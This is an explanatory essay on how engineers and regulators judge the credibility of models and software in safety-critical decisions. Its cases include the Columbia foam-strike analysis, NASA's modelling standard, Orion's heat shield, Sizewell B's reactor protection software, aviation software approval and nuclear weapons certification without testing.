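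The wing's leading edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, to which Crater didn't apply. The analysts instead used a similar algorithm, which engineers had validated in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It predicted that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that foam wouldn't penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees. The estimated impact angle ranged up to 20 degrees, so the conclusion that the foam hadn't penetrated the leading edge depended on this adjustment, which no test of foam on carbon-carbon supported.

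Investigators ran such a test in July 2003. As Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, they fired a 0.76 kg block of foam at a leading-edge panel at 777 feet per second, and it punched a hole 16 inches square. The damage surprised them. In an earlier test, a corner of the block had hit the panel and only cracked it, but this time the flat side hit. The damage depended heavily on the foam's orientation, which nobody could have determined from the launch film with much confidence.

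### How the analysis came to replace an inspection

The launch film did not clearly show the damage. Five camera sites around the launch pad could track the shuttle, but two missed the strike because of their angle of view or the atmosphere. Of the other three, one lost track of Columbia, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing. The engineers who reviewed the film had never seen such a large piece of debris hit the shuttle so late in its ascent, and they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit.

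Their chairman, Bob Page, made his request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request images from the military. CAIB counted three separate requests for imagery and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. On 22 January, managers withdrew an inquiry NASA staff had already made to the Defense Department, after finding no formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers assessing the damage had to show that it was serious before they could obtain the images they needed to determine how serious it was.

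The withdrawal of the request for images increased the model's influence. Until then, a photograph could have confirmed or contradicted its provisional estimate. After 22 January no new evidence was going to arrive, and the same calculation had to support the decision about re-entry, although nobody had made it more credible. On 24 January the mission managers heard that the analysis showed no threat to the safety of the flight.

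The model was not the only influence on managers' judgment of the foam strike. By the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had started, senior shuttle managers had said that the strike posed no safety issue. An email that day called the leading edge "extremely resilient" to impacts. Foam from the same part of the tank had also hit a booster rocket in October 2002, and managers had then accepted with little question that the next shuttle could fly. These beliefs were evidence of a kind, but none of them came from a test of foam this large on the leading edge, and the analysis gave them unwarranted technical support.

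Some of the reasons were organisational. NASA never formally made the group assessing the debris a "tiger team", so no shuttle manager led it and it had little guidance except a deadline. NASA was also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and the schedule had no slack left. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam, she mostly asked what it meant for the next flight. On 21 January she called the earlier argument for flying with the foam problem "lousy".

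Images of the damage would have been useful only if NASA could have acted on them. A NASA study for the board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. Inspection could therefore have been an independent barrier, because it didn't rely on Crater's assumptions. In the notation of expected loss, forgoing inspection raised q, the chance that nothing else stops the harm, close to 1.

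The model's poor applicability and the refusal to inspect were separate failures, and correcting either might have saved the crew. If engineers had tested large pieces of foam on leading-edge panels years earlier, the analysts would have known that a hole was possible. Or managers could have obtained the images and discovered the damage, even with a useless formula. The refusal to inspect seems the worse mistake, because applicability problems are common and an inspection would have helped with all of them, including those nobody had thought of.

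### The standard that NASA wrote in response

NASA issued an interim standard for models in 2006 and a full one in 2008. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), traces its origin to a 2004 NASA report on the lessons of the accident and to the board's findings. Most of its 43 requirements oblige teams to record something, such as the model's assumptions, known defects or uncertainties.

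An assessment begins with criticality, which combines model influence and decision consequence much as V&V 40 does. NASA offers this matrix as a guide that projects may adjust:

| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
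| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model's influence is rated "controlling" when the model is the only information that supports the decision. Catastrophic consequences are permanent disability or death, the loss of a spacecraft, or a cost overrun large enough to cancel a programme. As in V&V 40, the worst category has no upper limit.

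The colours determine how much of the standard applies. Models in red cells are "clear candidates" for meeting every requirement, while managers and NASA's technical authority decide what to do about models in yellow cells. There is no strong reason to apply the standard to models in green cells, although a team may choose to.

NASA then grades 11 credibility factors from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Five of them concern the model's development: the source and quality of the data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the work. The other six concern a particular use of the model, including whether that use is similar to earlier ones, how well the team knows the uncertainty in the results, and whether small changes in the inputs would alter the results. Teams may not average the grades, so a strong score for verification can't offset a weak one for validation.

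The levels for validation show what NASA regards as the best evidence:

| Level | Evidence for validation |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every output agrees with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across the whole range of operation |
| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, across a significant part of the range |
| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements of a representative system |
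| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound and fits the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

At levels 2 to 4 a more detailed model can take the place of the measurements if it has reached the same level itself.

The standard does not state that a 4 on every factor is enough for a controlling model with catastrophic consequences. It "levies no requirements with respect to what levels to achieve" and requires only that teams determine and report the levels. Each programme or project sets its own thresholds, which NASA's technical authority approves, and the decision-maker judges how far to rely on the model. A project could set a threshold of 2 for validation in the worst cell, miss it, and still comply if it reported the gap with a warning about the likely effect.

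A more serious difficulty in the same cell is that a model can't have controlling influence and the top grade for validation at the same time. NASA defines controlling influence as having no information about the real system in its real environment, none about a similar system in a similar environment, and no results from another model. Level 4, the top grade for validation, requires data from the real system in its operating environment, or a more detailed model that has already reached level 4. Either would count as other evidence and reduce the model's influence.

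NASA could answer that validation data are part of the model, so they don't count as separate evidence for the decision. This argument works for level 3, where engineers might test the real hardware in a laboratory and use the model to predict what happens in space. It is less convincing for level 4, because engineers with measurements covering the whole range of operation could answer most questions without the model. So in the highest-risk cell, the best evidence they can get is probably level 3, and often much lower.

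Under the standard, a team that uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning that states the limit and how far the team exceeded it, and assesses the consequences for the results. For Columbia, the team would have had to warn that the foam was 400 times too large for Crater's validated range and that nobody knew how this affected the error. A manager who read that could hardly have treated it as settled that Crater's predictions were conservative.

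The standard does much less about the refusal to inspect. It doesn't require managers to look for evidence beyond the model, and it doesn't require technical reviews, only a record of any that take place. It recommends reporting dissenting opinions but doesn't require it. Grading Crater's influence would at least have forced somebody to write down that the decision now depended on a calculation, and perhaps to ask why. NASA (2026) approved a revised handbook for users of the standard, with new guidance on AI models, so NASA's method now covers a type of model that the FDA's device guidance excludes.

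### Clearing Orion's heat shield for a crew

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, the uncrewed first flight of its Orion capsule around the Moon in 2022. The capsule's heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it protects the capsule. Pieces of the charred layer had cracked and come off. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that engineers were still considering whether to change the shield or the path of re-entry. The engineers had also found unexpected melting in the bolts that hold the crew module to the service module, and had modified the bolts and added thermal protection around them.

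To find the cause of the lost char, NASA cut about 200 samples from the shield. The team also used flight readings from pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers embedded at different depths to validate its computer models and work out when the char had come off. Engineers then tested blocks of Avcoat in an arc jet, a facility that uses very hot gas to reproduce the heat of re-entry. They concluded that gas trapped inside the material had built up pressure until the char cracked. As evidence, National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the shield did not suffer the same loss.

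The re-entry path had contributed to the pressure. On Artemis I the capsule performed a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising and then descending again. The Artemis II capsule was already assembled when engineers identified the defect, so NASA kept the shield and changed the path. A shorter distance from atmospheric entry to splashdown would reduce the time the Avcoat spent in the temperature range where the trouble had occurred.

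Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, publicly asked NASA not to launch a crew without a definitive design change, according to Infobae's *La NASA revisa el desempeño del escudo térmico de la nave Orión* (2026). His position has some force because a new re-entry path would protect the crew only if the investigators had found the right cause and the models correctly predicted how the old material would behave in conditions that no Orion capsule had flown through. The astronauts had no second shield if either was wrong. The flight director described the re-entry in the words Gioino (2026) uses as a title, *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right*.

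NASA's case was nevertheless much stronger than the one for Columbia. Data from a shield of the same material that had returned from the Moon supported the models, as did laboratory tests of the suspected mechanism. The change was meant to reduce the exposure that had caused the damage, whereas the Columbia analysts had to extrapolate to a far more violent impact than any in their tests. The models' influence would probably rate as moderate or significant on NASA's matrix, because other evidence existed, but either rating falls in a red cell when four lives are at stake.

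Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026. The first inspections found much less char loss than on Artemis I, which NASA (2026) described as consistent with the arc-jet tests. After a fuller analysis, NASA reported nine spots of char loss, down from 103, and said that the heat shield's performance had matched its predictions. It didn't publish a predicted number of spots, so outsiders can't tell how close the match was. Engineers were still testing samples and comparing how much material had worn away with the models' predictions.

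This is better evidence than the crew's survival, because NASA had attributed the damage to trapped gas and predicted that a shorter path would reduce it, and the damage fell by a factor of about ten. If trapped gas had been the wrong explanation, the shorter path might have made little difference. The flight therefore supports the models' explanation of the damage, at least for this shield on this path.

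One successful flight is very weak evidence of how often such a flight would fail. With no other evidence, one success in one attempt rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 95 percent. Any claim that the risk was small has to rest on the models, the ground tests and the measured margins, and a rare fault, such as one badly made block, might not appear in a single flight. Success had already misled people in the shuttle programme, where each safe landing after a loss of foam made the next loss look more acceptable.

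The flight also has limited relevance to the next shields. NASA has changed the Avcoat blocks for Artemis III to make their permeability more uniform, which should address the cause directly but makes the new shield different from the one that flew. Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit in 2027, and a capsule returns from there more slowly than from the Moon. If the schedule holds, the new design will first return from the Moon on Artemis IV in 2028, with astronauts aboard.

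## Reactor protection software and the limits of testing

One successful flight of Orion rules out very little. Software is much cheaper to test than a spacecraft, and engineers can run the same program thousands of times, so counting successes should tell them more. In the early 1990s, the British nuclear industry had to work out how much more, when Nuclear Electric was building the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk and wanted a computer to decide when to shut it down. Such a program is a decision rule, not a simulation, but it creates the same difficulty as a model with total influence. If it treats a dangerous reactor as safe, only something outside the program can prevent an accident.

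### The protection system at Sizewell B

A reactor protection system monitors signals such as coolant temperature and neutron flux. When a signal passes its limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction and operates the pumps and valves that limit the damage. Welbourne explains in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that the individual functions are not usually very complex, but there are many of them. Sizewell B was the first British reactor to use a computer for this, according to The Independent, and the program had about 100,000 lines of code.

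The reactor also has a secondary protection system with no computer in it. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four redundant channels in each system, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. This protects well against a broken sensor or processor, but not against a programming mistake that all four channels share. A minister told Parliament that the computer would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Of the two systems, only the computer would therefore protect against the rarest faults.

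Welbourne uses round figures to explain why more common faults need two protection systems. Regulators typically want less than one release of radioactivity in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection must fail on fewer than one in ten million of these occasions, which engineers call demands. But nobody can justify a failure rate much lower than one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 demands for a single system, because a human error in its design or manufacture can disable every channel at once. Protection against rare faults can be less reliable. If a fault occurs once in a thousand years and the computer fails on one demand in a thousand, the two should coincide once in a million years.

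Nuclear Electric originally needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the computer system. Hansard's *Sizewell B* reports that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed reactors, wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. Reviewers traced the requirements through to the code and checked that the machine code in the chips matched the source code. For dynamic testing, engineers connected a representative set of the equipment to a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates and fed the equipment randomly varied sequences of plant signals. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the harness. Welbourne puts the total effort at 250 person-years.

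Analysts also examined the code without running it, using a tool called MALPAS. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls this the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but some of the more complex code could not be analysed. The dynamic tests didn't represent the demands the reactor would actually make, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. Experts had to combine all this evidence informally, and they agreed that it supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ was enough, and the reactor got its licence on that basis.

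The British Computer Society thought this relied too heavily on the software. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported an open letter in which the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program and suggested upgrading the hardwired system. Nuclear Electric replied that the reactor's safety case did not need the software to work perfectly. This was a fair answer only if the hardwired system was reliable enough, which some of the government's own advisers doubted. At ten demands a year, a computer that fails once in a thousand demands fails once a century. To meet the target of one release in a million years, the hardwired system must then fail on no more than one in 10,000 of those occasions.

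*The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), by a study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, recommended that safety cases never require more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate. It gave the limit at the time on claims for software as 10⁻⁴. It also said that some plants may need a very simple back-up, possibly hardwired, because a system can plausibly be free of certain kinds of logical design fault only if it is extremely simple. British practice has since moved further in this direction. In the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, the hardwired system has a higher safety class than the main reactor protection system, an arrangement that the Office for Nuclear Regulation regards as good practice.

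### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a program as bad as p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

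The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. For 99 percent confidence it becomes 4.6, the logarithm of 100. The same formula applies to systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands.

| Claim | Tests without failure for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

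After Sizewell B was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test of roughly 46,000 demands on its protection software. If the software completed a test of that length without failing, the result would support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, which the earlier evidence could not. Testing can just about show that reactor protection software meets its reliability targets, because the targets are modest and each demand is a separate event that engineers can simulate.

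The calculation assumes that the tests meet conditions listed in slides from EDF Energy (2024). Testers must draw the tests at random from a realistic model of how people will use the device, no result may depend on earlier ones, and the testers must detect every failure. If they detect only half of the failures, they need twice as many tests. Applicability is a problem for software too. Littlewood points out that nobody can yet test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

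If the program fails during the test, engineers will want to fix the fault, but the fix may introduce a worse one. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and starting the count again.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Flight-control software has much stricter targets, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered how engineers might demonstrate such a figure, starting with plain testing. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

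Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Each time programmers remove a bug, the failure rate tends to fall, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to the trend. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell to 0.0008 by the sixth bug. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Programmers find the easy bugs first, and the remaining ones cause failures so rarely that debugging becomes very slow. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation.

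Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs from the same specification, each program fails on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote once a second. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, it could be as high as 10⁻². In the best-known experiment on this, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the others.

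Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but Butler and Finelli show that this would also take too long. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably see none. An engineer who then concluded that the versions fail independently could calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept weaker reliability requirements or give up on establishing the failure rate by experiment.

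Their own calculations include an exception. Testers could demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours in 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second. A protection system that acts only a few times a year is closer to this exception, but each realistic test takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

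Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. They showed that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t₀. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program may well have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but its makers can't show this by testing before they put it into service.

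### Starting from a stated confidence

Few assessors would accept that all failure rates are equally likely, because they know who wrote the program and how carefully. Bayesian inference lets them include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before testing. But nobody can honestly specify a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the program has no faults. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method then takes the worst result across all priors consistent with that belief.

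Take an assessor with that 90 percent confidence who wants to claim a failure probability no higher than 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of probability lies just above 10⁻⁴, because a program that only narrowly misses the target is the hardest to expose. After n tests without failure, Bayes' theorem gives:

confidence = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ)

With a prior confidence of 90 percent, it takes about 7,500 tests to reach 95 percent, compared with 30,000 without the prior. But if the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same step from 90 to 95 percent takes about 85,000 years of testing. A feasible test of 10,000 hours would raise confidence from 90 percent to only about 90.0001 percent. At the strictest targets, nearly all the confidence must therefore exist before testing begins.

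A small doubt about a reliability claim can also matter more than the claim itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived the worst-case probability of failure from an expert's claim and confidence in it. If an expert is 99 percent sure that a program's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, the worst case is that the program always fails if the expert is wrong, which makes the probability of failure on the next demand slightly over 1 percent. To guarantee that this probability is no more than 10⁻³, the expert would have to be 99.91 percent sure of the 10⁻⁴ claim.

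The initial confidence usually comes from the quality of the development process, analysis of the code and experience with similar programs. Only experience with similar programs could provide a frequency. By the 3/p rule, showing that at least 99 percent of programs from some process are free of serious faults would take about 300 such programs, all known to have no serious faults. Nobody has a record like that, so in practice the initial confidence is an expert's judgement. That judgement is useful when the tests can correct it if it is poor, as they can at 10⁻⁴, but not when the tests are too short to change it.

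### A second channel that may be perfect

An assessor can put more weight on a prior if it concerns something very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none. The result is a limit on the failure probability of the whole system:

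P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect)

If the back-up system is perfect, the pair never fails through a design fault. If the back-up is imperfect, the worst assumption is that it fails whenever the primary system does, so the pair is only as reliable as the primary system alone. Littlewood gives the example of a primary system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a 10⁻² chance that the back-up is imperfect. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for the pair, which would take three million demands to demonstrate by direct testing. If the primary system instead had the 10⁻³ failure probability accepted at Sizewell B, the same back-up would give 10⁻⁵.

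Multiplying is legitimate here because B's design either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand, so an input that is difficult for A can't make B less perfect. It was not legitimate for the three voted programs, because programs that each fail occasionally may fail on the same difficult inputs. The result is therefore far more useful than a claim that two programs are independent, and it gives a good reason to build the back-up from simple hardware. Other countries have been less cautious. According to Welbourne, the two computer-based shutdown systems at Darlington in Canada had separate claims of about 10⁻⁴, and their owners treated them as independent, which would imply 10⁻⁸. The regulator required a great deal of extra work, including about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. By the 3/p rule, these successes support only 3 × 10⁻⁴ for one system.

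Littlewood and Rushby's limit still has a gap, because the assessor may be wrong about both channels for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers have misunderstood the reactor. If they have, A fails on one demand in a hundred and B is not perfect; otherwise, both channels always work. Averaged over the two possibilities, A's failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and B's chance of imperfection is 10⁻², as in Littlewood's example. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶, but the system can fail with probability 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times higher. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) extended the original result, as did Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. The later paper replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

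Confidence in B comes from its simplicity and from formal proof, in which engineers show mathematically that a design meets its specification. Proof can't show that the specification is right. Welbourne mentions informal reports that, after very high-integrity software is handed over, about as many defects come from the requirements as from the programming. Even a claim that the chance of imperfection is only 10⁻² is therefore strong, although it is much easier to believe of a few relays than of 100,000 lines of code.

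### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators generally require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but they don't give software a failure rate of its own. The industry's main guideline, DO-178, grades software by what its failure could do to the aircraft. Level A, the strictest, covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers at this level must trace every requirement to code and tests, have independent people check much of the work, and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

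The 1992 edition, DO-178B, sets no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors because none of the estimation techniques examined during its drafting gave trustworthy results. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, later guidance still does not rely on reliability predictions from development data, for the same reason. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 makes more use of numbers. Engineers calculate the highest failure probability allowed for a safety function, convert it to one of four integrity levels and choose development techniques appropriate to that level.

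Littlewood accepts that good development is necessary for 10⁻⁹ but denies that it is enough. He says there is surprisingly little data on how reliably software from any given process performs. Even good data would give only an average, and an individual program could be much worse. Defenders of the aviation method can cite the excellent safety records of civil aircraft, and Littlewood agrees that these vindicate the claims made before the aircraft entered service. But he also mentions the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were equally competent and got it wrong.

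The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) appeared. If none had involved a catastrophic software failure, the 3/p rule would support an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of failure per flight, which is still about fifty times the 10⁻⁹ target. This evidence also came after regulators had approved the aircraft, too late to inform their decision.

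*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* more sensibly treats development rigour as a source of confidence that the software has no faults at all. Careful work gives no particular reason to expect a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ rather than 10⁻⁷, but it could make it fairly likely that the software has no serious faults. Regulators also don't need to be confident about an aircraft's whole life when they approve it, only about the first six months of a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports the next six months with more aircraft, and so on. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini later developed this "bootstrapping" argument for driverless cars.

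The mathematics is another use of conservative Bayesian inference. Let c be the initial confidence that the software is fault-free, and let s be its chance of surviving one demand if it isn't. After n demands without failure, the chance of surviving m more is:

(c + (1 − c) × sⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (c + (1 − c) × sⁿ)

Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. A very faulty program would probably have failed already, and a program with a very rare fault will probably survive the next stage, so the worst case lies between them. The results depend only on c and on the length of the next stage compared with past operation:

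| Length of the next stage | Chance of no failure if c = 90% | If c = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of past operation | At least 99.6% | At least 99.96% |
| Equal to past operation | At least 97.4% | At least 99.7% |
| Ten times past operation | At least 92.7% | At least 99.3% |

The middle row is a large improvement on the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini calculated, all of it due to the belief that the software may be fault-free. The table also shows why operators should expand slowly, but doing so doesn't remove the original doubt. With c at 90 percent, there may still be a 10 percent chance that the software eventually fails. Bootstrapping limits how much of that risk people take at one time and lets them stop after a failure. This is reasonable for aircraft, because regulators can ground a fleet after one crash, but not for a system whose first failure could be the catastrophe.

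### Extending the methods to learned components

Machine learning makes the necessary confidence harder to obtain. A program that compares temperatures with limits might be free of faults, but an image classifier trained on examples will certainly make some mistakes, so researchers can't start from the belief that it is perfect and have looked for alternatives. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes preliminary work that applies conservative Bayesian inference to classifiers, and research identifying cases where road testing can't feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability. It also discusses the Doer/Checker/Fallback architecture, in which a safety channel can block the vehicle's actions. The checker resembles Littlewood and Rushby's channel B, and engineers could justify similar trust in it if they kept it simple.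 They would lose most of that advantage if the checker needed another learned model to recognise pedestrians.

Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure. The result applies however the software was made, provided that failures behave like independent trials with a constant probability. Learned components can easily break this condition when their inputs drift from the training data.

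*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far safe driving in one setting supports a claim about another. Its numerical example uses a prior confidence of 80 percent and 90 percent confidence in the assumption that links the two settings. Adverse scenarios make up 9 percent of driving in the new setting and 14 percent in the old one, so the new setting is expected to be no worse. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, worst-case confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent, and more would hardly help, because the initial beliefs limit how high it can go.

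The failure probabilities in this example are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ per scenario, about the range engineers argued over at Sizewell B. Updates to a vehicle's software cause a similar problem. Some recent methods carry evidence from an old version over to a new one on the assumption that the update was an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption itself needs evidence, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour on inputs where no change was intended.

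## Nuclear weapons certified without explosive tests

The engineers at Sizewell B could run tens of thousands of simulated demands on their software. American weapons scientists haven't been able to test a complete nuclear weapon by exploding it since 23 September 1992, when the United States carried out its 1,030th and last nuclear test, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Senior officials have nevertheless certified since the mid-1990s that the weapons would work. Simulation now provides much of the evidence that explosions used to provide, so its influence is unusually high for such an important decision, although it isn't the only evidence.

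### Who signs the certificate

The U.S. Code requires a yearly assessment of the safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness of each type of weapon in the stockpile. The directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, each assess the weapons for which they are responsible. Each official must also state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, which test it would be and why no other option would work. They list separately any tests that might be useful but aren't necessary.

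The process takes about 14 months, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It ends when the Secretaries of Energy and Defense send the president a joint letter with unaltered copies of the reports from the directors and the commander, so any doubts a director reports reach the president in the director's own words.

*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) describes the reviews that come before the signatures. George Miller designed weapons at Livermore, later directed the laboratory and helped set up the programme that replaced testing. Each director hears from the design team, a team at the other design laboratory and an internal "red team" that looks for mistakes. Strategic Command has its own panel of experts. But they all use the same data, so they are more likely to catch a mistake in the analysis than one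 in the data.

### What simulation adds

Engineers can test most of a nuclear weapon as often as they like. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, count about 6,000 components in a typical modern weapon, and a test ban restricts only the nuclear subsystem. Engineers also fly weapons with instruments in place of the nuclear package, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the stockpile (NNSA, 2022).

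Scientists have three other sources of evidence about the nuclear subsystem. They take stored weapons apart and measure how the materials have aged. They carry out subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also use Livermore's National Ignition Facility, where lasers first ignited fusion fuel in December 2022, to study materials at temperatures and pressures close to those of a nuclear explosion. Each source covers only part of what happens. The simulation combines the parts and predicts what the whole weapon would do, which no permitted experiment can show.

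The main check on the simulation is the archive of past tests. According to the National Academies (2009), physicists calculate what the original instruments would have recorded, including the effects of sensors and cables, and compare that with the actual recording rather than with a result worked out decades ago. This has uncovered errors in the data, in earlier analyses and in the models. Some designers' notebooks are missing from the archive, and few people who remember the early tests are left to fill the gaps.

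Agreement with old tests is weaker evidence if the modellers tuned the code to match them. At the time of the National Academies' review, the codes contained four adjustable parameters where detailed physics was missing. During the testing era, according to Miller, modellers often needed different settings for different tests within one family of designs. Today one version can match a broad category of designs, often without significant changes, and measured physics has replaced some of the adjustments. This is progress because a model with less room for adjustment is less likely to match many tests by accident. But no single approach yet reproduces the whole archive, and modellers have been unable to check their predictions against a new explosive test since 1992.

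The archive has also exposed at least one serious error. In the 1960s, Livermore's physicists simulated past tests and found that the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Resolving the discrepancy took decades and required new theory, better simulation and experiments. Without measurements from real explosions, they might never have known that their codes had a problem.

### Margins and uncertainties

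In 2001 the laboratories began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. They identify the critical stages in a weapon's operation and choose a quantity that must pass a threshold at each one. As the National Academies explain, they then compare two figures:

M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

V is the lowest performance the scientists expect in normal operation, and T is their best estimate of the threshold below which the weapon fails. The margin M is V minus T. U₁ is how far the real performance could fall below V, and U₂ is how far the real threshold could lie above T. If M is larger than U₁ + U₂, the weapon should pass even when both errors are as large as the scientists think possible. The FDA's threshold test for medical models uses a similar comparison.

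An M/U ratio only slightly above 1 isn't reassuring, because U is itself an estimate. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, a report on a replacement warhead that Congress declined to fund, gives a goal of about 3 or more.

Suppose a machine needs at least 60 units of some quantity to work, and a simulation predicts 90. The engineers believe performance could be up to 5 units lower than predicted and the threshold up to 4 units higher. The margin M is then 30, the uncertainty U is 9, and M/U is about 3.3, which looks safe.

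The engineers got the figure of 5 by running the code many times with slightly different inputs. The code leaves out a physical process that could reduce performance by up to 25 units. Every run omits it, so no number of extra runs would reveal the mistake. When an experiment reveals the process, the engineers add 25 to U, which becomes 34, and M/U falls to 0.9. They can no longer claim that the machine will work, even though it hasn't changed.

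The result also depends on how the engineers combine the uncertainties. They could treat each figure as an independent standard deviation and take the square root of the sum of the squares:

| | U and M/U if the uncertainties are added | U and M/U with the square root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Known uncertainties only | 9 and 3.3 | 6.4 and 4.7 |
| With the omitted error | 34 and 0.9 | 25.8 and 1.2 |

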